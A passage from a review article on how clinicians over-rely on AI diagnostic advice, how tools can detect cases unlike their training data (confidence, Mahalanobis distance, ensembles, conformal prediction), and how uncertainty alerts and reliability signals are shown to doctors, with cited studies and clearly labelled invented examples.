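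Doctors' first diagnoses matched one of the AI's wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't, counting only cases where the AI was wrong. Only the difference of 17 percentage points might be over-reliance, and it wasn't statistically significant. Counting all agreement as over-reliance would have given a figure about three times as large.

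The tool also helped overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which they included the right one rose from 62% to 75%. The paper's listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

Doctors and language models probably make many of the same mistakes because the cases are difficult, and symptoms can mislead both in the same way. If so, a doctor's agreement with the tool is weakest as evidence that the tool is right in these difficult cases, where a second opinion would help most.

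### When the clinician can't check the advice

Less experienced clinicians tend to follow wrong advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

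Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology staff with more years of experience gave less weight to the AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify.

Experience protects clinicians less against wrong advice when the disease is rare, because few of them have seen much of it. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to identify five genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Each geneticist judged 18 photographs without the AI and then again with its prediction, and 13 also saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face.

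On faces with obvious signs of a syndrome, the AI raised geneticists' accuracy by about 14 points in both groups. On faces with subtle signs, their accuracy fell by 2 points with the prediction alone and by 8 with the explanation. The AI may have been wrong more often on the subtle faces, so the geneticists' difficulty in checking it is only one possible cause. The researchers chose syndromes that most geneticists have seen in practice, and typical examples of each, so the cases were familiar even though the diseases are rare.

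The danger for truly rare diseases is an inference. A disease that is rare in hospitals is probably also rare in the training data and unfamiliar to the clinician. The tool is then more likely to be wrong, and the clinician is less able to tell whether the region it marks or the sign it lists has anything to do with the disease.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool is wrong for 10% of patients with common diseases, and a doctor catches 80% of those errors. For patients with rare diseases, the tool is wrong half the time, and she catches 30% of the errors. She would follow wrong advice for 2 in 100 patients with common diseases and 35 in 100 with rare ones, because the tool is wrong more often for rare diseases and she misses a larger share of its errors.

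Some cases that are new to the tool are familiar to the clinician. A paediatric radiologist sees chest images of four-year-olds every day, so she is well placed to reject a bad reading from a model trained on adults. A nephrologist knows what a creatinine of 8.0 means in a man on dialysis. The risk of following wrong advice should be highest when the case is new to both the tool and the clinician, as with a new disease, or when the clinician on duty is not a specialist.

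### Distrusting a tool and still following it

Clinicians can lose trust in a tool without relying on it any less. When the AI's prediction was wrong, geneticists who saw explanations lost an average of 0.15 points of confidence in their diagnoses on a five-point scale, compared with 0.06 for those who saw the prediction alone. But accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 20.5 percentage points with explanations and 21.3 without. The explanations seem to have made the geneticists a little more doubtful without changing their answers. The groups were small, and Sümer and colleagues measured confidence in the diagnosis, which is not quite the same as trust in the tool.

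In the first drug experiment, doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how many patients they treated. Attitudes sometimes matter, since sceptical clinicians were less likely to agree with AI in some studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, but measuring attitudes is a poor substitute for observing decisions.

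Clinicians may not notice that AI is influencing them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two earlier studies. In one, by Gaube and others, clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. In the other, by Prinster and others, the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on the AI, and they were largely unaware of this.

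*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both over-reliance on AI and sharp losses of trust after errors. It also notes that reliance can change while stated confidence stays the same.

The AICare interviews are therefore less of a contradiction than they first appear. The chief physician who said a doctor couldn't trust a conclusion that contradicted common sense was describing trust, and the interviews don't show what he or she would have done with the next prediction.

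The kind of error probably matters too. AICare's text included a warning about a digestive disease that the patient's record ruled out, which a doctor could check in seconds. The *JAMA* heat maps were just as absurd to their designers, but clinicians had to know how to read a heat map to see that. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, poor explanations did help the participants, who had training in reading x-rays, spot a wrong suggestion.

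These results suggest that clinicians tend to reject advice when the explanation contains a mistake in terms they use every day and can check against what they know. They are more likely to follow the advice if the mistake is subtle or they can't read the explanation's format. This is an inference from studies with different tools, tasks and participants. To test it, researchers would have to give similar clinicians the same wrong advice with a sensible, a subtly wrong or an absurd explanation, and record both their trust and their decisions.

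If the inference is right, the same tool could have both problems. Clinicians might stop trusting it because it explained a correct prediction with an absurd sentence, yet follow its wrong advice on a rare disease because nothing in the explanation looked wrong to them.

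## Can a tool detect that a case is unfamiliar?

Clinicians may miss an error when nothing in the explanation looks wrong, so it would help if the tool warned them when a patient is unlike its training data. Developers have built many detectors to do this. Most score each case and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUC, which here means the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one.

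### Why the model's own confidence is a poor test

The simplest detector flags any case on which the model's confidence is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that low confidence means the model can't distinguish between its labels, not that the case is new. The model was 95% confident on the four-year-old's x-ray, even though the case was new to it. In the paper's tests on everyday photographs, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

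Confidence is no better at detecting unfamiliar cases in medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. Confidence distinguished unfamiliar images from similar-looking familiar ones with an average AUC of 0.53. One model was trained to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled something a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos and 94% on videos of robotic kidney operations in pigs, which show instruments absent from its training data.

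Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, trained a model to recognise four kinds of skin lesion and then tested it on 362 images of other diagnoses. Its confidence separated these from familiar images with an AUC of 0.502, no better than chance.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. Similar images usually get similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new case's features lie from those of the training cases. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, usually left in squared form:

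$$D(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

e(x) is the new case's list of features, and μ_c is the average list for training cases with label c. The matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The minimum selects the label whose average is nearest to the new case.

Suppose a network has only two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One new patient has the values 2 and 2, and another has 2 and −2. Both are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but D, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is about 4 for the first patient and 80 for the second, because the two features normally rise and fall together. D can therefore detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

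In the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUC of 0.79 on the similar-looking images, well above the AUC for confidence. Its AUC ranged from 0.63 on microscope images of tumour cells to 0.96 on brain scans. A version that combines distances from several layers of the network averaged 0.96, but the researchers had tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have. This version was also much better at detecting a change of scanner than a new type of cell photographed on the same scanner.

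Distance-based detection fails when the network has no feature for whatever makes a case unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs. Its AUC was 0.54, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The network that names surgical instruments seems to have largely ignored background smoke in the videos, so light smoke was hard to detect.

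Developers might instead add an "anything else" label and train the model on examples of it. This works only if the examples resemble the unfamiliar cases that later turn up. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. The model correctly labelled bottles and cans "anything else" but often mislabelled hamsters and mice.

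The most encouraging clinical result for detectors that use features comes from tumour classification. Pathologists can identify a tumour from its DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on the DNA. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue, and counted brain tumours of types absent from the training data as unfamiliar. Their best detector represents each sarcoma class as a single direction among the features and flags samples that align with none of them. It reached an AUC of 0.976, and a detector that measures the distance to the five nearest training samples reached 0.974. The paper reports the AUC for the Mahalanobis distance inconsistently, as 0.91 in its comparison table and 0.61 in its text.

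The brain tumours and sarcomas were measured on different arrays, so the detector might have been responding to the array rather than the tumour. However, the brain tumour collection included some tumour types that also occur among the sarcomas, and those samples mostly got low scores. This suggests that the array was not the main cause of the high scores.

Alom and colleagues also tested 33 clinical samples of tumour types outside the training data, chosen because a classifier in clinical use had got them wrong. That classifier had given 14 of its 33 wrong answers a confidence above 0.9. The new detector separated the 33 samples from familiar sarcomas with an average AUC of 0.976, and those it accepted as familiar were closely related to tumours in the training data. The sample is small, but studies in this field rarely test real cases of types missing from the training data.

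### Disagreement among several models

The two invented risk models agreed on every training patient but gave scores of 1 and 6 to the patient who was awake on a ventilator. A hospital that ran both models would have noticed the disagreement. An ensemble uses such disagreement as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. It consists of several models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. The models should agree where they had plenty of training data and diverge where they had none.

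Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested this on the health records of intensive care patients. Eight models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, and the researchers used the spread of the predictions to detect unfamiliar patients. They created these patients artificially, by replacing entries in some records with random numbers and entries in others with values from other patients, much as SHAP does.

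They also tested a type of model whose uncertainty is designed to grow with distance from the training data. Both detectors used a threshold that flagged 30% of ordinary patients.

| Detector | Missed, random entries | Missed, swapped entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| Distance-aware model | 0.6% | 22.3% |

The better detector predicted deaths about as well as the other approach. But both approaches missed many of the swapped-entry patients, who are the more realistic test, even though they flagged almost a third of ordinary patients. Some misses may be excusable, because swapping one normal heart rate for another hardly changes a patient's data. Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well these artificial patients represent real ones.

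*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used real images from endoscopy, in which doctors look inside the body with a camera. Its definition of unfamiliar was rougher. An image counted as unfamiliar if its pixel dimensions differed from those of the training images, as a stand-in for changed equipment. Five models learned to spot abnormalities in the gut from 837 images of one size. On 5,909 images of other sizes, their combined AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when the researchers split the same collection at random. The share of abnormal images that the models caught fell from 95% to 42%. The smaller training set probably explains part of the drop.

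The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction p:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the ensemble is certain and 1 when p is 50%. After the random split, it averaged 0.51 for wrong predictions and 0.10 for right ones. On the images of other sizes, the averages were 0.41 and 0.29. Entropy was still higher for wrong predictions, but the difference was much smaller on these images, where errors had become common. The test measured how well entropy identifies wrong predictions, not how well it identifies unfamiliar images.

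The entropy (H) of several models' average prediction doesn't distinguish disagreement between the models from uncertainty within each one. If two models both predict 50%, the average is 50% and H is 1 bit. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average and H are the same, even though these models disagree. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' predictions isolates the disagreement, leaving 0 bits for the first pair and 0.53 for the second.

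Li, Lu and colleagues argue that even a pure measure of disagreement between models can miss unfamiliar cases, because the models converge as they are trained on more data of the same kind and can then agree on unfamiliar cases too. In one of their experiments, detection got worse as the training set grew.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible diagnoses that should include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version works like this:

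1. Set aside 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. A patient whom the model gives 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 15% for asthma gets a list of the first two. A longer list means more uncertainty. The guarantee is

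$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where y is the true diagnosis, C(x) is the list and α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. The share of patients whose list includes the true diagnosis is called coverage.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the guarantee holds for any model, however bad. But it assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new patients and the set-aside patients are random draws from the same pool. That assumption fails for a four-year-old when the pool is made up of adults. With a pneumonia score of 95%, her list would contain only pneumonia and would look as certain as a list can. If the model had no label for her disease, no cut-off could put the right answer on the list.

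The size of the failure varies a lot. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90% covered only 22% to 25% of patients from another hospital. Two of the models gave nearly every patient a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. Coverage for the skin lesion model of Shakir and colleagues fell only from 90% to 84% on smartphone photographs. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) reports that four conformal methods for pancreatic cancer, some of which included a correction for the shift, reached at most 85% coverage in a second group of patients, against a target of 95%.

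The kidney study proposes using a fall in coverage as an alarm. This is reasonable for a hospital checking a tool over several months. But calculating coverage requires the true diagnoses, and the result describes a group of patients, so it can't warn a doctor about an individual patient.

Recalibrating a tool with local data can restore the guarantee. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a network for retinal scans whose coverage was 75% at a new site. After the researchers recalibrated it with labels for 10% of the local data, coverage rose to 95%, mostly because the lists became less specific. The average list grew from 1.04 diagnoses to 1.91, and the share of patients with a single diagnosis fell from 95% to 21%.

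Coverage is also guaranteed only on average, so it can fall short for some groups. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a 90% guarantee that is met with 92% coverage for white patients, who make up 95% of the population, and 62% for black patients. In their own test on familiar skin images, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for melanoma.

Conformal prediction can still be useful when new data differ modestly from the training data. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (2025), a lymphoma classifier misclassified 129 of 789 samples from an outside dataset, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those as uncertain. This figure doesn't show how many correct classifications the conformal version also flagged, and a method that flagged every sample would have caught all 129 errors.

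### Monitoring the explanation itself

A less common approach is to check whether an explanation differs from the model's usual ones. *GAIA* (2023) proposed this for everyday images, after finding that the gradients used to make heat maps contain more extreme values when the image is unfamiliar.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps*, built a detector for medical images on a related idea. It draws a heat map, erases the marked regions and runs the network again. On a familiar image, the map should mark what the network relies on, so erasing it should change the features a lot. If they barely change, the detector flags the image. The score is the average squared change over the d features:

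$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(v_i - v_i')^2$$

Here v is the list of features before erasing and v′ is the list afterwards.

With a small network trained on skin lesions, the detector identified chest x-rays from a pneumonia dataset as unfamiliar with an AUC of 0.996, and head CT scans with an AUC of 0.988. Using the network's confidence instead gave AUCs of 0.75 and 0.93. The detector's results are excellent, but the task was easy. A skin tool rarely receives a chest x-ray, and a simple check of the file type might catch one. The test doesn't show whether the method can distinguish a child's chest x-ray from an adult's.

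The available tests on cases closer to the training data are less promising. In the chest x-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the position of the heat map was a weak guide to the model's errors, even at a new hospital. Shakir and colleagues measured how stable their explanations were when they slightly blurred, brightened or compressed an image. The average stability score was 0.75 on familiar images and 0.74 on smartphone photographs, with only 16 images in each group. They didn't try to use stability to flag unfamiliar images, and a difference that small would not have made it useful for that. Shakhovska and colleagues tested a monitor on social media posts, so their results are not clinical evidence.

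For tables of patient data, a developer could store the usual attribution profiles and flag any new profile that is far from them. With a simple model, this may flag no cases that a check of the input values would miss. Suppose creatinine has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data of the invented hospital model. The dialysis patient's value of 8.0 is then 14 standard deviations above the mean. The attribution is that distance times a fixed weight, so the bar of 2.8 is also 14 standard deviations from its usual value.

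An attribution monitor would also miss an unusual value in any input the model doesn't use. This could be an advantage, since that value can't change the prediction, but the input may still matter to the patient. In more complicated models, attributions aren't just rescaled inputs, so monitoring them might reveal something that monitoring the inputs would not.

### How many flags would be false?

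Even a good detector raises many false flags when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's next 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It would correctly flag 16 cases, miss four and wrongly flag 49, so only about one in four of its 65 flags would be right.

The hospital can move the threshold. The table assumes that the detector's scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for familiar cases and one for unfamiliar cases. Under that assumption, the detector in the example would have an AUC of about 0.96, close to that of the tumour detector.

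| Familiar cases wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar cases caught | Total flags | Correct flags | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| 5% | 80% | 65 | 16 | 4 |
| 20% | 95% | 215 | 19 | 1 |

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an unfamiliar case than to raise a false flag. Moving from the top row to the middle one catches five more cases but adds 39 false flags, or about eight per extra case. Moving from the middle row to the bottom one adds 49 false flags per extra case. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three if a missed case does as much harm as between 8 and 49 false flags. The bottom row might be justified if a false flag takes a radiologist ten seconds, and the top row if it sends a patient for another scan.

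This calculation assumes that clinicians take every flag seriously. Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones, can change the answer. If doctors ignored half the flags at the middle threshold, they would act on only eight of the 20 unfamiliar cases. They would do better with the strict threshold, which catches 11, if its fewer false flags kept them paying attention. A threshold like the one in the health records study, which flags 30% of ordinary patients, would raise about 294 false flags per 1,000 cases, which is probably too many for a busy ward.

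Failing to detect an unfamiliar case isn't always harmful, because the tool may still be right. Lunit's software read children's x-rays well although it was trained only on adults, so a detector that flagged every child would have cast doubt on many correct readings. Li, Lu and colleagues similarly argue that when equipment changes, a model that stays accurate is often better than one that only detects the change.

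A hospital can set the share of familiar cases that the detector wrongly flags, but not the share of unfamiliar cases that it catches. To flag 5% of familiar cases, the hospital can run the detector on its ordinary patients and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. The share of unfamiliar cases caught at that threshold depends on what those cases are. Catching 80% of brain tumours in a test is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector will catch cases involving children or a new scanner.

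The total number of flags can be informative even when most individual flags are wrong. If the detector usually raises about 65 flags per 1,000 cases, chance alone would almost never increase the total to 100. Such an increase would suggest a change affecting many patients, such as a change in the scanner or the mix of referrals. The hospital could investigate without asking clinicians to respond to every flag.

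## What should clinicians be shown on an unfamiliar case?

A correct flag helps a patient only if the clinician understands it and acts differently because of it. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first study of how alerts about unusual cases affect the people who see them.

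Eight physicians, four of them radiologists, each read 26 chest x-rays for pneumonia with a mock-up of an AI tool. The tool showed a prediction and a confidence figure, plus a heat map when it predicted pneumonia. On some x-rays, it also showed one of four alerts.

| Alert | When it appeared | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | Confidence of 97% to 99% | Seven of the eight physicians |
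| Very low confidence | Confidence of 53% to 55% | All four non-radiologists; the radiologists were divided |
| Unusual input | The x-ray looked like a child's | All four non-radiologists and one radiologist |
| Unusual heat map | The map centred on an area outside the lungs | Three non-radiologists; the least popular alert overall |

The children's x-rays only simulated unfamiliar cases. The researchers took them from the public dataset used to train the model, picking images that looked like children's, and the alert labeled them as unlike the training data.

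Four physicians said the unusual-input alert led them to disregard the AI's suggestion, which is what a developer would hope for. One found it useful to learn that "the AI model hasn't seen as many kids". Others disliked the alert. One called an AI that was "making an excuse for itself" a nuisance, and another had to read the alert several times to understand it. A third physician said the confidence figure was all they needed, but a model trained only on adults can be 95% confident about a child's x-ray.

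Radensky and colleagues suggest that the non-radiologists liked the alerts more because they depend more on the AI. That is plausible, but the groups were very small. If the five people who wanted the unusual-input alert had been divided at random between the two groups, one group would have contained four of them about one time in seven.

The wording of the heat-map alert confused people. One physician thought it implied "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion", when it meant that the AI was less reliable than usual. The researchers concluded that the alert has to state this plainly.

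Physicians often noticed the odd heat maps without being alerted, and ignored them. One saw a map over the patient's neck and head, said it made no sense, and still thought the patient might have pneumonia. Another trusted the AI more after the alert, because the AI had flagged its map as probably wrong. Such alerts could therefore increase clinicians' trust in a tool in cases where its advice is less reliable.

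### Confidence alerts did not improve accuracy

The follow-up study measured accuracy, but only for the two confidence alerts. The radiologists in the first study had liked these best, and the other two seemed to need more design work. Thirty-three radiologists rated how suspicious 18 x-rays were for pneumonia on a seven-point scale, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. The tool gave confidence alerts for one set of nine x-rays and no alerts for the other.

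The alerts did not significantly change how far the radiologists moved towards the right answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. The radiologists also showed no significant preference for the version with alerts.

This is only weak evidence that such alerts don't work. In each comparison, each radiologist saw only one x-ray with the alert and one without it. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, the radiologists had already read an average of seven of the eight x-rays with extreme AI confidence figures correctly, so they had little room to improve. The flagged figures were 51%, 56%, 96% and 99%, and 99% is obviously high even without an alert.

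The study also didn't test alerts on unfamiliar cases, where a high-confidence alert might do harm. The 95% confidence for the four-year-old's x-ray is almost high enough to trigger one.

### What researchers have tested since

No one seems to have published a test yet of whether telling clinicians that a case is unfamiliar improves their decisions. Later studies have mostly tested ways of showing uncertainty on ordinary cases, with mixed results.

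In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on MRI scans. When they also saw the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a step meant to help physicians adjust their trust in an AI's list of diagnoses made no significant difference to their accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave radiographers heat maps and percentage confidence for bone x-rays. This feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong.

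The wording of the uncertainty may matter. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested people who were screening images for skin cancer. They adjusted their reliance better when the tool expressed its uncertainty as a frequency, such as "3 out of 10", instead of a percentage, such as "30%". An accurate uncertainty figure was not enough on its own. People were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 80% of the time, so they still rejected a lot of good advice.

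For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight AI experts. Most wanted to be able to compare the patient in front of them with the people in the training data, and wanted specific warnings about when not to use a tool.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, watched 25 physicians work through complex sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information, such as a patient's unusual features and the treatments that similar patients had received. How much the physicians valued a piece of information depended partly on whether it added to what they already knew. By that standard, pointing out that a patient is four is useless to the doctor reading the child's x-ray. It would be more useful to tell her that the model's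 training data included no children.

In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) argue that physicians mainly need help judging how reliable each piece of advice is. They propose showing calibrated confidence scores, alerts for unfamiliar cases and relevant past cases, but they do not test this proposal in an experiment.

### The tool's record on similar patients

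*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing a localized reliability signal, which is the AI's accuracy on past cases that resemble the current one. The recommendation is based on a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy didn't.

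The study appears to be the one reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were American adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. One of the five groups had no AI.

The AI was right about 80% of the time. To produce the signal, the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups by their characteristics, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the group each person belonged to, for example 82.5%.

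The table gives the results over 40 guesses, for which the AI made eight wrong predictions. The confidence and similar-case figures were misleadingly high (above 80%) for four of these and suitably low for the other four. The last two columns compare the odds of following wrong advice with the odds for people who saw only the prediction.

| What people saw | Correct guesses | Odds of following wrong advice, figures high | Odds of following wrong advice, figures low |
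|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people helped, but no more than showing a plain confidence figure. A low accuracy figure made people more sceptical of wrong advice, but a high one nearly doubled the odds that they followed it. Gurney and colleagues describe the accuracy figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results support this only in comparison with the confidence figure, which raised the odds of following wrong advice even more, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

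Participants also learned the right answer after every guess, which may have taught them how to use the figures. Clinicians rarely get such quick feedback.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed an earlier version, in which users read how an AI performs on a group described in words, such as "images with low exposure". A doctor can check whether a patient belongs to the group "children under six" much more easily than whether the patient belongs to a group defined by ten splits in a decision tree.

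### When there are no similar patients

The signal is weakest for unfamiliar patients, because the tool has few or no similar past cases. Suppose a tool was right for 80% of similar past patients. The table shows how uncertain that figure is for different numbers of patients.

| Similar past patients | Tool was right for | 95% confidence interval for its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |
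| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 0 | – | No estimate |

Five similar patients are too few to tell whether the tool is nearly perfect or wrong more often than right. If there are none, the tool can only report that it has no record on such patients.

Software can easily hide this problem. A decision tree puts every new case into one of its groups, however strange the case is. If developers built the tree from adult x-rays, the four-year-old would land in a group of adults, and the tool might report 90% accuracy on "similar patients". To avoid this, developers could use a detector of unfamiliar cases to limit how much a "similar" patient may differ from the new one, and show the number of patients behind each figure.

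Testing can supply the missing record if such patients exist somewhere. For example, Agarwal and colleagues tested Lunit's software on children, and a doctor could use the share of false alarms they found. For a new disease, nobody can produce such a record until enough patients have a confirmed diagnosis.

### Showing similar past cases

A tool can show the past cases themselves instead of a figure. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. The tool showed its prediction alongside four x-rays from patients confirmed to have the predicted disease. The physician could then judge whether the new x-ray looked like those four.

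When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with these examples, 65% with a heat map, 64% with the prediction alone and 45% without AI. The differences between the three kinds of AI help could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, they were right 24% to 27% of the time whatever they saw, so the examples didn't help them catch its errors.

Prinster and others compared two kinds of explanation, again on chest x-rays: highlighted regions and similar images from past cases. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that when the AI was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with highlighted regions and 85.3% with past cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Accuracy with past cases was therefore 7.5 points lower when the AI was right and 2.5 points higher when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the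 same however often the AI was right, past cases would be the better choice only for a tool that was right less than a quarter of the time.

The results are better outside medicine. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples reduced over-reliance in tasks that used tables and text, while feature scores led to it.

None of these studies selected unfamiliar cases. For the four-year-old, Solomon and colleagues' method would retrieve four adults with pneumonia. If the display gave their ages, the doctor might realise that the tool had no closer match. Searching for the most similar x-rays, whatever their diagnosis, could also reveal this. But a search always returns a closest case, even if it is a poor match, so the tool would also need to show how similar that case is.

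### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would change the output. For the hypothetical dialysis patient, it might be "the predicted risk would be 20% instead of 57% if creatinine were 3.8 instead of 8.0". This describes the model accurately, but it repeats the model's mistake of treating his usual creatinine as a sign of danger.

For an x-ray, the counterfactual is an altered picture that the model would classify as healthy. It could expose a shortcut, for example if changing only the letter in the corner changed the diagnosis. It couldn't show the doctor that the model would be more reliable if the patient were an adult, because the model has never learned the difference between a child and an adult. The altered picture also might not look like a real child's x-ray, just as some of the altered heart scans in *MiMICRI* didn't look real.

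Most of the evidence on counterfactuals in medicine concerns people's opinions of them. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, summarises an experiment by Naiseh and others in which medical professionals reviewed prescriptions with counterfactuals or other explanations and reported their own trust. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people standing in for patients were more satisfied with counterfactuals than physicians were. Satisfaction is a poor guide to what clinicians should be shown, since participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues preferred the type of explanation that misled them most.

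### Explanations in specialists' own terms

A tool can also explain its diagnosis using the signs that specialists already look for. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested such a tool with 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an AI that gave no explanation. This gain is small, roughly half an image out of each dermatologist's 16.

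The eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points in the image when the lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. This suggests that dermatologists check hard cases more carefully, at least in a study where they have time to.

Specialists can check this kind of explanation against the image, which probably makes its mistakes easier to notice than those of a heat map. But the tool may lack the terms to describe a rare case. If it can name only the signs of melanomas and moles, it has to describe a third disease using those signs, and some of them may really be present, as with the lopsided but harmless mole in the study by Xu and colleagues.

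### The child's x-ray, before and after

The example below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. At present, the doctor sees something like this, with a coloured patch over the right lung:

> Pneumonia: 95%

A more useful message might be:

> The tool reported pneumonia on this x-ray, but it was trained only on adults' x-rays, and your patient is 4. In a test on 200 children aged 1 to 5, it reported pneumonia in 100, of whom 60 had pneumonia and 40 did not. Read the x-ray yourself before you use this result. If you rarely read children's x-rays, call the paediatric radiologist on duty before you decide on treatment.

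The new message leaves out the 95%, which doesn't measure how often the tool is right about children. It also leaves out the heat map, which can't show that the patient is unfamiliar. Whether to leave out the prediction too is a separate question. If nobody had tested the tool on young children, the second paragraph would have to say so instead of giving figures.

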